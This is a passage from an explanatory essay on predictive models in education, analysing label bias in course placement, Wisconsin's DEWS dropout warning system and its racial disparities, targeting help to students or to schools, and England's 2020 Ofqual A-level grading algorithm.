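Researchers differ on how much the inputs matter once the label is wrong. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes a later guide by Obermeyer and colleagues, which says that a model trained to predict a biased stand-in will be biased whatever its inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that dropping an input can still help if it strongly affects the recorded label but has little to do with the outcome the developer cares about. School B's vacancy is such an input, since it lowers the pass rate but has nothing to do with how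 well prepared the students are. If the model's inputs exclude the school and anything correlated with it, all 200 students get the same score, which correctly ranks them as equally prepared. The district would still have to lower its cut-off to admit any of them.

Student tracking differs from the health care case in three ways. First, a sick patient can have low medical bills, which makes cost a wrong label for her health, but a failing grade in algebra correctly records that a student failed, and she faces the consequences. Second, the hospital could have used diagnoses and lab results as a better label. A district has no such alternative, because it has no record of how B's students would have done with a qualified teacher, and state test scores also depend on teaching. Third, a high score brought hospital patients extra help, while in course placement it puts a student in a harder class.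 A dropout warning system is closer to the hospital program. Poor resources raise a student's predicted risk and move her up the list for help, so the same inequality in the data can benefit her.

Districts have some choice of label. Liu, Raji and colleagues note that no one can observe "academic success" directly, so institutions use stand-ins such as graduation. Course grades and transcripts have the same weaknesses as labels that they have as inputs. A state exam avoids differences in grading but still reflects the teaching students received. Labels that depend on a professional noticing something need particular care. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) shows that a model trained on doctors' diagnoses of diabetes underestimates patients' risk, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Black patients, for example, tend to visit primary care doctors less often than white patients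 with similar health. A model trained to predict which children teachers will identify as gifted could fail in the same way at schools where nobody is looking for them.

Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond "Fairness"*, object that researchers who test educational models for fairness seldom ask whether the goal of the prediction is desirable, or whether students want it. The objection is reasonable for course placement, where a district can compare error rates between groups for years without asking whether passing algebra in eighth grade is the right outcome to predict.

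### Outcomes that nobody observed

The selective labels problem arises in most districts because only students who were let into the course have a result. It did not arise in the two-school example, where all 200 students in the training data took algebra. The problem is separate from unequal teaching, although *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that the two can occur together.

Suppose 100 students have the same borderline test score. Their teachers admit the 30 who seem most persistent, and 24 of them pass. Of the 70 left out, 35 would have passed. The recorded pass rate is 80 percent, but the true rate for all 100 is 59 percent. If a district relies on the recorded rate and admits everyone with the score, fewer will pass than it expects. If pushy parents had secured the places for weaker students instead, the recorded rate would be lower than the true rate.

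Testing the model on more old records won't reveal the error, because those records have the same gap. Medical testing has a version of this problem. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes showed that a diagnostic test's measured accuracy can be wrong if only some patients get the follow-up that confirms whether they have the disease. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized the problem for machine learning in 2017, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists student placement among the settings where it occurs. Researchers have since measured such errors in college placement.

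A common correction gives extra weight to the admitted students who most resemble the excluded ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail, even if the records include everything the decision-makers knew. If a school never admitted anyone with a certain kind of record, there is nobody to give extra weight to. They suggest filling in some of the missing outcomes using cases where experts consistently make the same decision. This would be risky in schools, because teachers who all exclude the same kind of student may all be wrong, and their mistake would then enter the training data as if it were a real outcome.

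Schools that don't offer a course produce no labels for it. A model for eighth-grade algebra is therefore trained only on data from schools that teach it, which tend to have fewer low-income students. If another school later adds the class, the model's scores for its students will be based on results from other schools.

### Who will succeed and who will benefit

Even a perfect forecast of success doesn't show what difference a placement makes. Suppose that a district has one seat left in an accelerated class, and that it somehow knows three students' chances of completing precalculus by the end of high school:

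| Student | In the ordinary class | In the accelerated class | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 90 percent | 94 percent | 4 points |
| Luis | 45 percent | 70 percent | 25 points |
| Dana | 30 percent | 20 percent | −10 points |

Luis would benefit most from the placement, but a rule that picks the student most likely to succeed gives it to Maya, who hardly needs it, and a rule that puts the worst-off student first gives it to Dana, whom it would harm. The benefit is the expected value of Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is a student's result with the placement and Y(0) is the result without it, but a student's record can contain at most one of these results.

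*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyzed an experiment on more than 53,000 community college students at the City University of New York. The university sent a randomly chosen group extra texts and emails about renewing their financial aid applications. In 2017, the messages raised the share who filed by the deadline from 37 to 43 percent. A college with a limited budget would have done best to start with students who had a middling chance of filing, and targeting those least likely to file was a very poor strategy. By messaging half of all students, the college could have had about 75 percent of the benefit of messaging everyone. But a reminder is a small intervention that mostly helps people who are nearly there already, and intensive tutoring might do most for students who are further behind.

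Predicting an outcome also doesn't show which kind of help to give. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) discusses a college that wants more first-year students to return. Some students lack the math they need, and others work too many hours. Midterm grades may predict well who will leave, but a diagnostic math test is more useful for deciding whom to tutor.

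Their mathematical model can be illustrated with 1,600 hypothetical students, of whom a quarter lack the math and a quarter, independently, are overworked. A student returns only if she has neither problem, so 900 return and 700 leave: 300 lack only the math, 300 are only overworked, and 100 have both problems. A perfect forecast identifies all 700, but if the college tutors all of them, it keeps only the 300 whose sole problem was math. A diagnostic test identifies the 400 who lack the math, and tutoring them keeps the same 300 students with 300 fewer tutoring places. The test is a much worse forecast of who will leave, since it misses the 300 students who are only overworked. Liu, Barocas and colleagues prove that, within their model, predicting the outcome is never the best basis for action unless a single action is decisive for everyone.

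Colleges and parents mainly ask whether a student will succeed. A student who fails a course may lose tuition, time and confidence, so her parents reasonably want to know the risk before she enrolls. A school can also check its forecasts of success against the results of the students it admits. It can never check how much one student was predicted to benefit from taking one class instead of another, because she takes only one of them.

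Benefits are also hard to estimate. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) used data from five randomized trials, including a Tennessee experiment that put some kindergartners in classes of 13 to 17 instead of 22 to 25. In most of the trials, people with worse prospects gained somewhat more on average, but their gains varied widely. In simulations with accurate estimates of benefit, choosing people by benefit did much better than choosing those at highest risk, usually even for a policymaker who cared most about the worst-off. In most of the trials, however, the available information was not enough to estimate benefits accurately, and most districts have no randomized trial at all.

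Some decisions don't require an estimate of benefit. Liu, Raji and colleagues borrow an example from a 2015 article by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain. The umbrella doesn't affect the weather, and its benefit in the rain is obvious. Course placement does require an estimate of benefit, because the class can change how much a student learns, and how much it helps varies from student to student.

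A predicted chance of success is therefore easiest to defend as a minimum requirement, used to keep students out of a course they would almost certainly fail. It is a weaker basis for choosing among students who could all manage the course, because those with the highest scores may gain the least from it. A district also can't use it to decide whether to change the course itself. At School B, a parent who asks about her child's chances should hear 50 percent, but the district also needs to know that a qualified teacher would help 30 more students pass.

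## School and district data as predictors of dropout

A dropout warning system should bring extra help to students with a low predicted chance of success, whereas the same prediction would keep them out of an accelerated class. Wisconsin ran a statewide system, the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), from 2012 to 2023. In 2011, the state's education department had asked for $20 million in grants to struggling districts, according to *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, The Markup's summary of its 2023 investigation. Governor Scott Walker cut the grants, along with nearly $800 million of other state money for schools, and the department began piloting DEWS the next year.

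### How Wisconsin scored its students

DEWS estimated the chance that each student in grades six through nine would graduate within four years of starting high school. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) lists more than 40 inputs. Most describe the student, including her test scores, attendance, suspensions, changes of school, race, disability and eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch. The rest are environmental inputs, such as the size of the student's grade at her school, its average test scores, and the share of her classmates who are poor or not White.

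Every year, the department trained new models for each grade on the five most recent cohorts whose graduation results it had, which meant using old records. The model for eighth graders in 2020–21 used records of students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.

The department turned each score into one of three labels, using a cut-off of 0.785 and a margin of error that was about 0.03 for nearly everyone:

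- *High risk*: the score plus the margin is below 0.785.
- *Low risk*: the score minus the margin is above 0.785.
- *Moderate risk*: everything in between.

A student with a score of 0.75 was labeled high risk, and one with 0.76 was labeled moderate risk. The department chose the cut-off of 0.785 to get a suitable number of students under each label. It also let schools set their own cut-offs, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*. Students with too little data got no score, and the department warned schools not to assume that these students were safe. After the pandemic canceled the 2020 state exams, the department reused older results, so an eighth grader's score in 2020–21 relied on tests taken in sixth grade.

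High school counselors mainly used the labels to decide which incoming ninth graders to look at first. About two thirds of districts logged in to the system at least once a year, but fewer may have acted on what they saw. Of the 80 districts that answered an informal survey by The Markup, 38 percent said they used the predictions.

### How accurate the scores were

Perdomo and colleagues compared the scores of about 215,000 eighth graders with what happened to them later.

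| Label | Share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | about 83 percent | nearly 97 percent |
| Moderate risk | about 6 percent | 83 percent |
| High risk | about 11 percent | under 70 percent |

The labels clearly separated students by risk, but because the low-risk group was so large, they still missed many students who fell behind or dropped out. These figures imply that out of 1,000 students, about 33 labeled high risk, 10 labeled moderate risk and 25 labeled low risk did not graduate on time. The high-risk label therefore identified about half of the students who did not graduate on time, while more than a third of those students had been labeled low risk.

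A common measure of this kind of accuracy is the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen student who graduated on time had a higher score than a randomly chosen student who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. DEWS had an AUC of 0.80, somewhat below the 0.86 that its designer, Jared Knowles, estimated in early work.

However, the scores were poorly calibrated. Students at every level graduated more often than their scores implied. This doesn't change the students' ranking, but a counselor should not have read a score of 0.6 as a 60 percent chance.

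The Markup reported that DEWS was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. That is close to Perdomo and colleagues' figure for the high-risk group, but "wrong" is harsh. The cut-off was 0.785, so many students labeled high-risk had a predicted chance of graduating well above one half. Even with perfectly calibrated scores, many future graduates would have received the label. But a teacher who sees a red mark beside a name may think the student will probably drop out.

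### Whether the high-risk label helped

Students with a high-risk label graduate less often than others, so comparing the two groups' graduation rates can't show whether the label helped. Perdomo and colleagues instead used a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares students just on either side of a cut-off. A student whose score plus margin was 0.784 got the high-risk label, and one at 0.786 did not, though the two were otherwise much alike. If schools gave labeled students more help and the help worked, students just below the cut-off should graduate more often than those just above it.

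Among 1,888 students within 0.01 of the cut-off, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The moderate-risk label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points compared with the low-risk label (interval −2.7 to 7.1). Doubling the width of the band, which brought in 3,461 students, reduced the estimate for the high-risk label to 2.4 points.

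The study could not distinguish a 5-point effect of DEWS on students with the high-risk label from no effect. A 5-point effect would be large, about the same as the gap in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. The Markup, which saw the findings before publication, therefore overstated them when it reported that DEWS had no effect on these students. The study also provides little evidence about students far below the cut-off, who might have received help with or without a label.

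If the effect was small, the most likely reason is that schools got a list of names and little else. The state could deliver the data to administrators, but how it was used depended on the school. Clune and Knowles (2016), in *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools*, drew on an unpublished survey of principals to argue that the link between DEWS and help for students was weaker than it could be. They considered staff time the most important resource for using such a system well, and struggling schools tend to have little of it. Sara Croney, the superintendent of Maple School District, told The Markup that the state had handed over the data and told schools to figure it out.

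Randomized trials have tested warning systems that give schools more support. In 2014, the U.S. Department of Education began a trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states (Faria et al., 2017). About half of the schools, chosen at random, adopted a system that included a staff team, regular data reviews, and steps for matching students to help and tracking their progress. After a year, these schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions and no smaller share of students with low grade averages. Many had struggled to set up the system. Mac Iver and colleagues reached similar conclusions in 2019 after a two-year trial in 41 schools.

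These trials give better evidence of cause and effect than the Wisconsin study, but one or two years is too short to learn whether students who have just started high school will graduate. No study has yet shown convincingly that an early warning system raises graduation rates, and none has ruled out this effect.

### False alarms and who comes first for help

The Markup found that DEWS raised false alarms significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for White students, which suggests that it exaggerated the risk for students of color. Perdomo and colleagues, however, found that White students had lower scores than non-White students with the same actual chance of graduating, so a school working up from the lowest score would help the White students first. White students with scores of around 0.35 graduated at a rate of 80 percent, as did non-White students with scores closer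 to 0.6.

An invented example with 1,000 students in each group shows that both findings can be true. Every student with a score of 0.35 or 0.60 gets the high-risk label.

| Score | White students | White graduates | Non-White students | Non-White graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 50 | 40 (80 percent) | 200 | 130 (65 percent) |
| 0.60 | 50 | 45 (90 percent) | 200 | 160 (80 percent) |
| 0.95 | 900 | 882 (98 percent) | 600 | 570 (95 percent) |

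Among students with an 80 percent chance of graduating, White students score 0.35 and get help before non-White students, who score 0.60. Yet 290 of the 860 non-White students who graduated (34 percent) had been labeled high risk, compared with 85 of the 967 White graduates (9 percent). This false alarm rate is higher for non-White students because many more of them have low scores, and most students with low scores still graduate.

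This explanation assumes that the false alarm rate is the share of all graduates who were labeled high-risk. In the example, false alarms make up a larger share of the high-risk labels for White students (85 percent) than for non-White students (73 percent). Recalibrating the scores for each group would correct the order in which students get help, but it would not equalize the false alarm rates. In the example, only the 200 non-White students with a 65 percent chance of graduating would still be below the cut-off. The 130 of them who graduate would be false alarms, equal to 15 percent of non-White graduates, while there would be no false alarms among White graduates.

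Some false alarms may have had worse consequences than an unneeded meeting with a counselor. Middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" program, which included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black students from Wisconsin wrote that it felt wrong for their skin color to affect whether the state called them high risk, especially since the predictions were so often mistaken.

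A high-risk label could therefore harm students of color. It stigmatized many who were going to graduate anyway. Where schools did use the scores to ration help, it also gave students of color who were in real danger of dropping out lower priority than White students at no greater risk.

### Helping schools instead of ranking students

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed scores for individual students. They trained two new models on about 160,000 eighth graders and tested them on another 40,000. One model used all the inputs. The other used only environmental inputs, which now included census and financial data on each district, such as median income, adults' education and spending per student. The second model gave the same score to every student in the same environment.

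They then compared the 11 percent of students each model rated riskiest, since DEWS had labeled that share high risk. Of the students picked by the model with all the inputs, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent of those picked from environmental inputs alone. Adding individual inputs raised the AUC by 0.08, or about 10 percent, which implies that the environmental model had an AUC of about 0.80. DEWS had achieved the same AUC using all its data on each student, though its task was harder because it predicted outcomes for later cohorts, while the new models were trained and tested on students from the same years.

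The environmental model predicted dropout as well as it did because Wisconsin's school districts are highly segregated by income and race. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools produced 10 percent of its dropouts. Their graduation rates were close to 70 percent, about the same as for students labeled high-risk. More than two thirds of the five schools' students were Black or Hispanic, and over 90 percent qualified for free or reduced-price lunch.

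From this, Perdomo and colleagues argued that the state could direct help to schools and districts without producing fewer extra graduates. Suppose that help raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 points. A student at 68 percent gains as much as one at 61 percent, but a student already at 99 percent can gain at most 1 point. According to the other model, no student on the environmental model's list had a chance above 85 percent, so helping the students on either model's list should produce the same number of extra graduates.

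The crucial assumption is that help adds the same number of points for everyone who isn't almost certain to graduate. Another possibility is that it rescues a fixed share of those who would otherwise fail, say one in eight. In the test data, 11 percent is about 4,400 students, and the two assumptions give different answers:

| Students chosen by | Would not graduate without help | Extra graduates if help adds 5 points for everyone | Extra graduates if help rescues one in eight |
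|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 1,716 | 220 | 215 |
| Environmental inputs | 1,408 | 220 | 176 |

Under the second assumption, using individual inputs produces 22 percent more graduates. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that help may instead work better for the students chosen by environment, who were closer to graduating. Their attendance was 91 percent, compared with 88 percent for those chosen by individual inputs, and their test scores were about 0.7 standard deviations below the mean instead of 1.1. But in most of the trials that Sharma and Wilder analyzed, people with worse prospects gained somewhat more. None of those trials tested help for likely dropouts, and the Wisconsin data are too noisy to settle the question.

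Sending help to schools also leaves out struggling students in good schools. About 10 percent of the students in the test data, or around 4,000, were not on the environmental model's list even though the other model put their chance of graduating below 90 percent. That is almost as many students as were on the list. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these students attend better-resourced schools, where counselors have fewer students at risk and more time for each of them. This is probably true of many such schools, but it isn't guaranteed for any given student. Even if a program prevented every dropout in the five worst schools, 90 percent of the state's dropouts would remain, so a program aimed at schools would have to reach many more than five.

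Still, the proposal has advantages that don't depend on the exact size of the effects. The state could choose schools without individual records of race or discipline. It could pay for smaller classes or better buildings, which can't be provided to one student alone. It could also start years earlier, because a district's poverty and spending are known when a child enters kindergarten, before the child has any suspensions or test scores.

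Perdomo and colleagues caution against applying their results to places with a very different social geography, such as New York City. If rich and poor students attend the same schools, a model that uses only school-level data will make the same prediction for both.

### When individual predictions are worth having

A state can check how much individual inputs add to its predictions. Hardt and Kim (2022), in *Backward baselines*, propose predicting the outcome from people's backgrounds alone and comparing the errors with the full model's. They argue that if the full model does little better, officials should hesitate before basing policy on it. For well-calibrated models, the reduction in average squared error equals the average squared difference between a person's full score and their score from background alone. In Wisconsin, individual inputs reduced the squared error by 0.005. The square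 root of that is about 0.07, so a student's full score typically differed by about 7 percentage points from the score based on her environment alone. This difference is modest for most students but could matter a great deal to one near the cut-off.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024), in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, consider when the extra information is worth its price. In their mathematical model, an agency can pay for predictions and help the worst-off individuals, or it can give the money to the worst-off schools and let them distribute the help. In a simple version where the chosen schools help all of their students, the second method is sure to do at least as well if

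p / B ≥ r × (1 − g × (1 − B / C))

Here p is the price of prediction, B is the budget, C is the cost of helping every student, and r is the average share of a school's students who are too well off to benefit fully. Inequality between schools is g, so this share ranges evenly from r × (1 − g) in the worst school to r × (1 + g) in the best.

Suppose r is 50 percent and the budget covers a tenth of all students. With g at 0.8, the share of well-off students ranges from 10 to 90 percent, and giving the money to schools is the safe choice if predictions would use up at least 14 percent of the budget. With g at 0.2, the share ranges only from 40 to 60 percent, and that threshold rises to 41 percent. The case for prediction is weaker if schools can steer help away from students who don't need it.

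But predictions can be cheap. Knowles (2015) noted in *Of Needles and Haystacks* that DEWS needed only data that districts already had to report. In this model, when accurate predictions cost almost nothing, giving money to schools can at best match them. The case for funding schools in Wisconsin therefore depends less on the price of prediction than on how concentrated the need was, how help works, and what schools can do with money that they can't do with a list of at-risk students.

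Need may also be less concentrated than a map of a segregated city suggests. In *Who Pays the RENT?*, Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025) studied outreach to tenants at risk of eviction in St. Louis, one of the most segregated cities in the United States. Canvassers reached considerably more high-risk households by going to selected addresses than by knocking on every door in the worst neighborhoods. Shirali and colleagues assume that local staff already know who doesn't need help. Mashiat and colleagues accept that this may hold in schools, where teachers know their students, but not for a canvasser on an unfamiliar street.

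If a state does choose which schools to help, it may not need very precise estimates of how much each would benefit. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (Casacuberta and Hardt, 2026) considers how to choose schools for a program that can serve only some of them, so that it does the most good. Rough estimates are enough to classify schools far above or below the cut-off, and schools near it benefit by similar amounts, so confusing them makes little difference. With 100 schools, getting within 5 percent of the best possible result would take data from on the order of 2,000 students, compared with 40,000 for precise estimates of every school's benefit. The data must come from a study that can measure the program's effect, such as a randomized trial, and not from ordinary records like Wisconsin's.

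Money spent on better predictions could instead pay for helping more students. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) provides a method for comparing the two options with an agency's own data, and concludes that no general rule fits every program. Earlier theoretical work had found that when a program reaches only a small share of people, adding places usually does more good than improving predictions. In the figures above, using individual inputs gains only about 39 extra graduates, even if help prevents one in eight dropouts. Helping students on the environmental list produces 4 extra graduates per 100 students helped, so the state could get the same gain by helping roughly 1,000 more students, or somewhat more because the next students on the list would be at lower risk. Which option is cheaper depends on how the cost of a year's tutoring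 or counseling compares with the cost of the data.

Waiting for better data can also leave an agency less able to improve people's lives, even as its individual predictions grow more accurate. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali et al., 2025) shows this effect and finds that inequality drives it. The result comes from a simple model, but it fits the argument for helping poor districts early.

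### The system since 2023

The state at first defended DEWS. A spokesperson told The Markup that the analysis was not racist and called it "math that reflects our systems". According to The Markup, however, the department had known since 2021 that the predictions were unfair. García Mathewson (2023) reported in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that by September 2023 the department was studying its warning systems and considering changes. In the same article, Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, suggested that schools use data on whole groups when that is enough, which would also protect students' privacy.

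On October 12, 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the DEWS data from its website for districts, along with a similar system for college and career readiness. In its letter to district administrators, the department called this a pause to explore tools that would meet the current needs of schools and students. It did not mention race, false alarms or doubts about whether the labels helped.

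Nearly three years later, in August 2026, the department's website still listed the data as unavailable and the system's future as under evaluation. The department told districts to use their local data to prevent dropouts, which leaves each district to decide which students are at risk and to find the money to help them.

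## Grades fitted to a school's past results

In England in 2020, a school's past results helped set the grades its students used to apply to university, whereas in Wisconsin, data about a student's school affected a warning that counselors could ignore. English students usually take A-level exams at 18, most often in three subjects. Grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. After the government canceled the 2020 exams on March 18, the exam regulator, Ofqual, had to find another way to grade about 718,000 A-level entries.

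Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) reports that schools submitted the grade each student would most likely have got in each subject's exam, and ranked their students from strongest to weakest. The teachers' grades were too high overall, with 37.7 percent of entries at A or A*, compared with 25.2 percent in the 2019 exams. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day, though every year some students have a bad one.

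Ofqual's main objection to using these grades was that some schools had been more generous than others, a problem that also affects ordinary course grades. A student at a cautious school would have lost out to an equally good student at a generous one. Ministers had also directed Ofqual to keep national results close to those of earlier years. Research suggested that teachers are better at ranking students than at predicting their grades, so Ofqual kept the rankings. Except in small classes, it replaced the teachers' grades with a distribution based on the school's own past results.

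### From a school's history to a student's grade

The exam boards applied Ofqual's model separately to each subject in each school. They began with the school's results in that subject from 2017 to 2019. They then adjusted these results if this year's students had done better or worse than their predecessors in GCSEs, the exams that English students take at 16. The formula was

P_k = c_k + r × (q_k − p_k)

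Here P_k is the share of this year's class predicted to get grade k or better, and c_k is the share of the school's 2017–2019 students who did. q_k is the share of this year's class who would get grade k or better if they did as well as students nationally with similar GCSE results, and p_k is the same estimate for the 2017–2019 students. The boards could not find GCSE results for everyone, so r is the share of students with known results in this year's class or in the earlier ones, whichever is lower. If r is zero, P_k equals c_k, the school's past results.

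To calculate q and p, the boards sorted past students from across the country into ten groups by average GCSE result and recorded the grades each group had got. In Ofqual's illustration, 36.1 percent of the top group got an A* and 78.6 percent got an A or better. In the fifth group, the figures were 0.5 and 6.7 percent.

In Ofqual's example, 6.7 percent of a school's past students got an A*. The GCSE results imply 6.5 percent for this year's class and 5.2 percent for the earlier ones, and r is 0.89. The prediction is 6.7 + 0.89 × 1.3, or about 7.9 percent. In a class of 35 that is 2.8 students, which the boards round to three, so the first three students in the teachers' ranking get an A*. The next five get an A, and so on. A student's own GCSE results affect her grade only by slightly changing the distribution for her whole class.

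Finally, the boards gave each student an imaginary mark based on her position, on a scale where an A began at 500 and an A* at 600. They then moved these boundaries so that the national results in each subject matched a prediction, which could change the grades of students close to a boundary.

The formula carries a school's past weaknesses forward because it starts from the school's own results and adjusts them only for a change in GCSE results. If earlier students did worse than students elsewhere with the same GCSEs, the formula predicts the same shortfall for this year's class. Hiring a qualified teacher would not change the prediction, as with School B's algebra class. Likewise, a school that used to teach unusually well keeps its advantage, even if its best teacher has left.

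### A strong student in a class of 20

Suppose 60 students at a school took a subject between 2017 and 2019. None got an A* or an A, 9 got a B, 18 a C, 18 a D and 12 an E, and 3 failed. This year's class of 20 has the same mix of GCSE results as the earlier classes, except that Amina, who is in the top group, replaces one student from the fifth group. All the GCSE results are known, so r is 1.

The student whom Amina replaces had a 6.7 percent chance of an A or better, and Amina has a 78.6 percent chance. That raises the predicted share for a class of 20 by 71.9 / 20, or 3.6 percentage points. The same calculation for the other grades gives:

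| | A* | A or better | B or better | C or better | D or better | E or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results in 2017–2019 (percent) | 0 | 0 | 15 | 45 | 75 | 95 |
| Change because of Amina (points) | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Prediction (percent) | 1.8 | 3.6 | 18.4 | 47.0 | 75.7 | 95.1 |
| Students in the class of 20 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 15 | 19 |

Amina's teachers rank her first, so she gets an A. Her imaginary mark is about 560, and she can get an A* only if the national A* boundary falls by 40 marks. Yet more than a third of past students with GCSE results like hers got an A* in the exam. At a school where 30 percent of past students got an A*, and where this year's GCSE results were no different, she would have got one even if her teachers had ranked her sixth in a class of 20.

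The result is worse for her if she is a late developer. Suppose her GCSE results put her in the fifth group, but she has since become the best student the school has had in years. The class now looks exactly like the earlier ones, so the adjustment is zero and the best grade available is a B, unless the national boundary for an A falls to her mark of 483 or below. Her teachers can rank her first, but the ranking does not record how far ahead of the second student she is.

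The school's past results also constrain grades at the bottom of the class. Because 5 percent of past students failed, the student ranked last out of 20 gets a U, even if her teachers expected a D.

Ofqual's *Requirements for the Calculation of Results in Summer 2020* (2020) allowed a school to appeal on behalf of an atypical minority of students, and the exam board could then give those at the top of the ranking the grades their teachers had given them. But the school could appeal only after the results came out, when universities were already deciding whom to admit.

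### Small classes and private schools

The results of a few past students are a poor guide to the next few, so Ofqual relied less on a school's history if its classes were small. It measured size by

H = 1 / (0.5 / n + 0.5 / m)

where n is the number of students taking the subject this year and m is the total for the earlier years. If H was below 5, students simply got their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, the boards blended the teachers' grades with the model's, and above 15 they used only the model.

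For a class that had stayed the same size for four years, H is one and a half times the number of students. Classes of three or fewer would therefore keep their teachers' grades, and classes of ten or more would get only the model's grades. In a class of six, H is 9, and the teachers' grades would count for 60 percent.

Relying on teachers' grades for small classes was a reasonable answer to the statistical problem, but it gave those classes an advantage because the grades were generous. Ofqual had expected this. It could have kept national results steady by lowering everyone else's grades, but it decided this would be unfair to students in larger classes and let overall results rise.

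The effect was large in subjects that few students take. In Latin, 72 percent of schools had classes small enough to keep their teachers' grades, and the share of students with an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the statistical prediction. In math, 9 percent of schools had such classes, and the difference was 0.4 percentage points.

Private schools, which tend to have smaller classes, gained more top grades than other schools:

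| | A or better, 2019 | A or better, 2020 model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private schools | 43.9 percent | 48.6 percent | 4.7 |
| Comprehensives (non-selective state schools) | 19.8 percent | 21.8 percent | 2.0 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5 percent | 20.8 percent | 0.3 |

The number of top grades rose by about a tenth at both private schools and comprehensives, so their gains were similar in relative terms. The colleges, which often teach large classes, gained almost nothing in either absolute or relative terms.

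Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* groups schools slightly differently and reports increases of 5.4 points for private schools and 2.7 for comprehensives. It attributes the differences between types of school mainly to small classes. About 8 percent of private schools' entries were in classes that kept their teachers' grades, compared with 5 percent at comprehensives and under 1 percent at sixth-form colleges.

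These fully exempt classes cannot explain the whole difference. When Ofqual later gave all students at least their teachers' grades, private schools' share of top grades was 17.1 points higher than in 2019. If the exempt 8 percent had gained that much, they would have raised the overall private-school figure by only about 1.4 points. The same calculation for comprehensives gives 0.7 points. Classes that got a blend of the two grades probably account for much of the rest, and some of it may reflect stronger students.

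### Ofqual's tests for bias

Ofqual responded to concerns about fairness by comparing the gaps between groups of students in 2020 with the gaps in earlier exam results. It divided students into three equal groups by how deprived their neighborhoods were. The share with an A or better rose from 20.0 to 21.0 percent in the poorest third and from 27.6 to 28.3 percent in the richest, so the gap narrowed slightly. The gap between students eligible for free school meals and other students widened from 6.1 to 7.1 points, but it had been 6.7 points in 2018. Ofqual considered such changes normal fluctuations and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias.

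I find this convincing, but the test only checks whether the 2020 grades were more unequal than earlier exam results. If poorer students had done worse in those exams because their schools had fewer resources, a model that reproduced the same gap would pass.

A model can also pass while making serious mistakes about individuals, because opposite mistakes cancel out in a group average. For example, 20 schools in poor neighborhoods might each have a class of 20. At ten of them, a tenth of past students got an A, and at the other ten, nobody did. The model awards two As at each of the first ten schools and none at the others, 20 in total. Exams might also have produced 20 As, but 15 at the first ten schools and 5 at the others. The model's average for poor neighborhoods would then be right, even though five students lost an A they would have earned and five others gained one they would not have.

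In Ofqual's tests on GCSE English, schools' actual results changed more from year to year than the model's predictions did. Ofqual took this as a sign that the model would not widen gaps between groups. But the stability of the predictions worked against a student in her school's best class for years, because it kept her class's grades close to the school's past results.

Ofqual also tested how accurately the model would have predicted the 2019 grades, and compared that accuracy with the consistency of ordinary exam marking. In classes of ten or more, the model's predictions were within one grade for more than 90 percent of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. However, a single grade can decide whether a student gets into a particular university. Ofqual also assumed in these tests that the ranking of students was correct, so the results did not reflect mistakes teachers might make.

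Whether the model was harsh on poorer students depends on what one compares it with. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) gives the results for each group under both the model and the teachers' grades, from which one can calculate the gap between the richest and poorest thirds:

| Gap in percentage points | 2019 exams | 2020 model | 2020 teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or better | 7.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
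| C or better | 7.7 | 6.4 | 4.3 |

The model reduced the share of students with a C or better more among poorer students than richer ones, although the gap between them was still smaller than in the 2019 exams. The share with an A or better fell slightly more among richer students. Ofqual warned against firm conclusions because research suggests teachers overestimate disadvantaged students' grades more than others', and because students who already do well have less room to be overestimated.

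### The withdrawal of the model

Students received the model's grades on August 13, 2020. The model had lowered 39.1 percent of the teachers' grades and raised 2.2 percent. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but about 177,000 of the 275,000 students had at least one grade lowered and none raised.

Students protested, and on August 17 Ofqual announced that every student would get the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's. For 97.8 percent of entries, this was the teachers' grade. The share of grades at A or better was 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019, an increase that Ofqual had designed the model to prevent.

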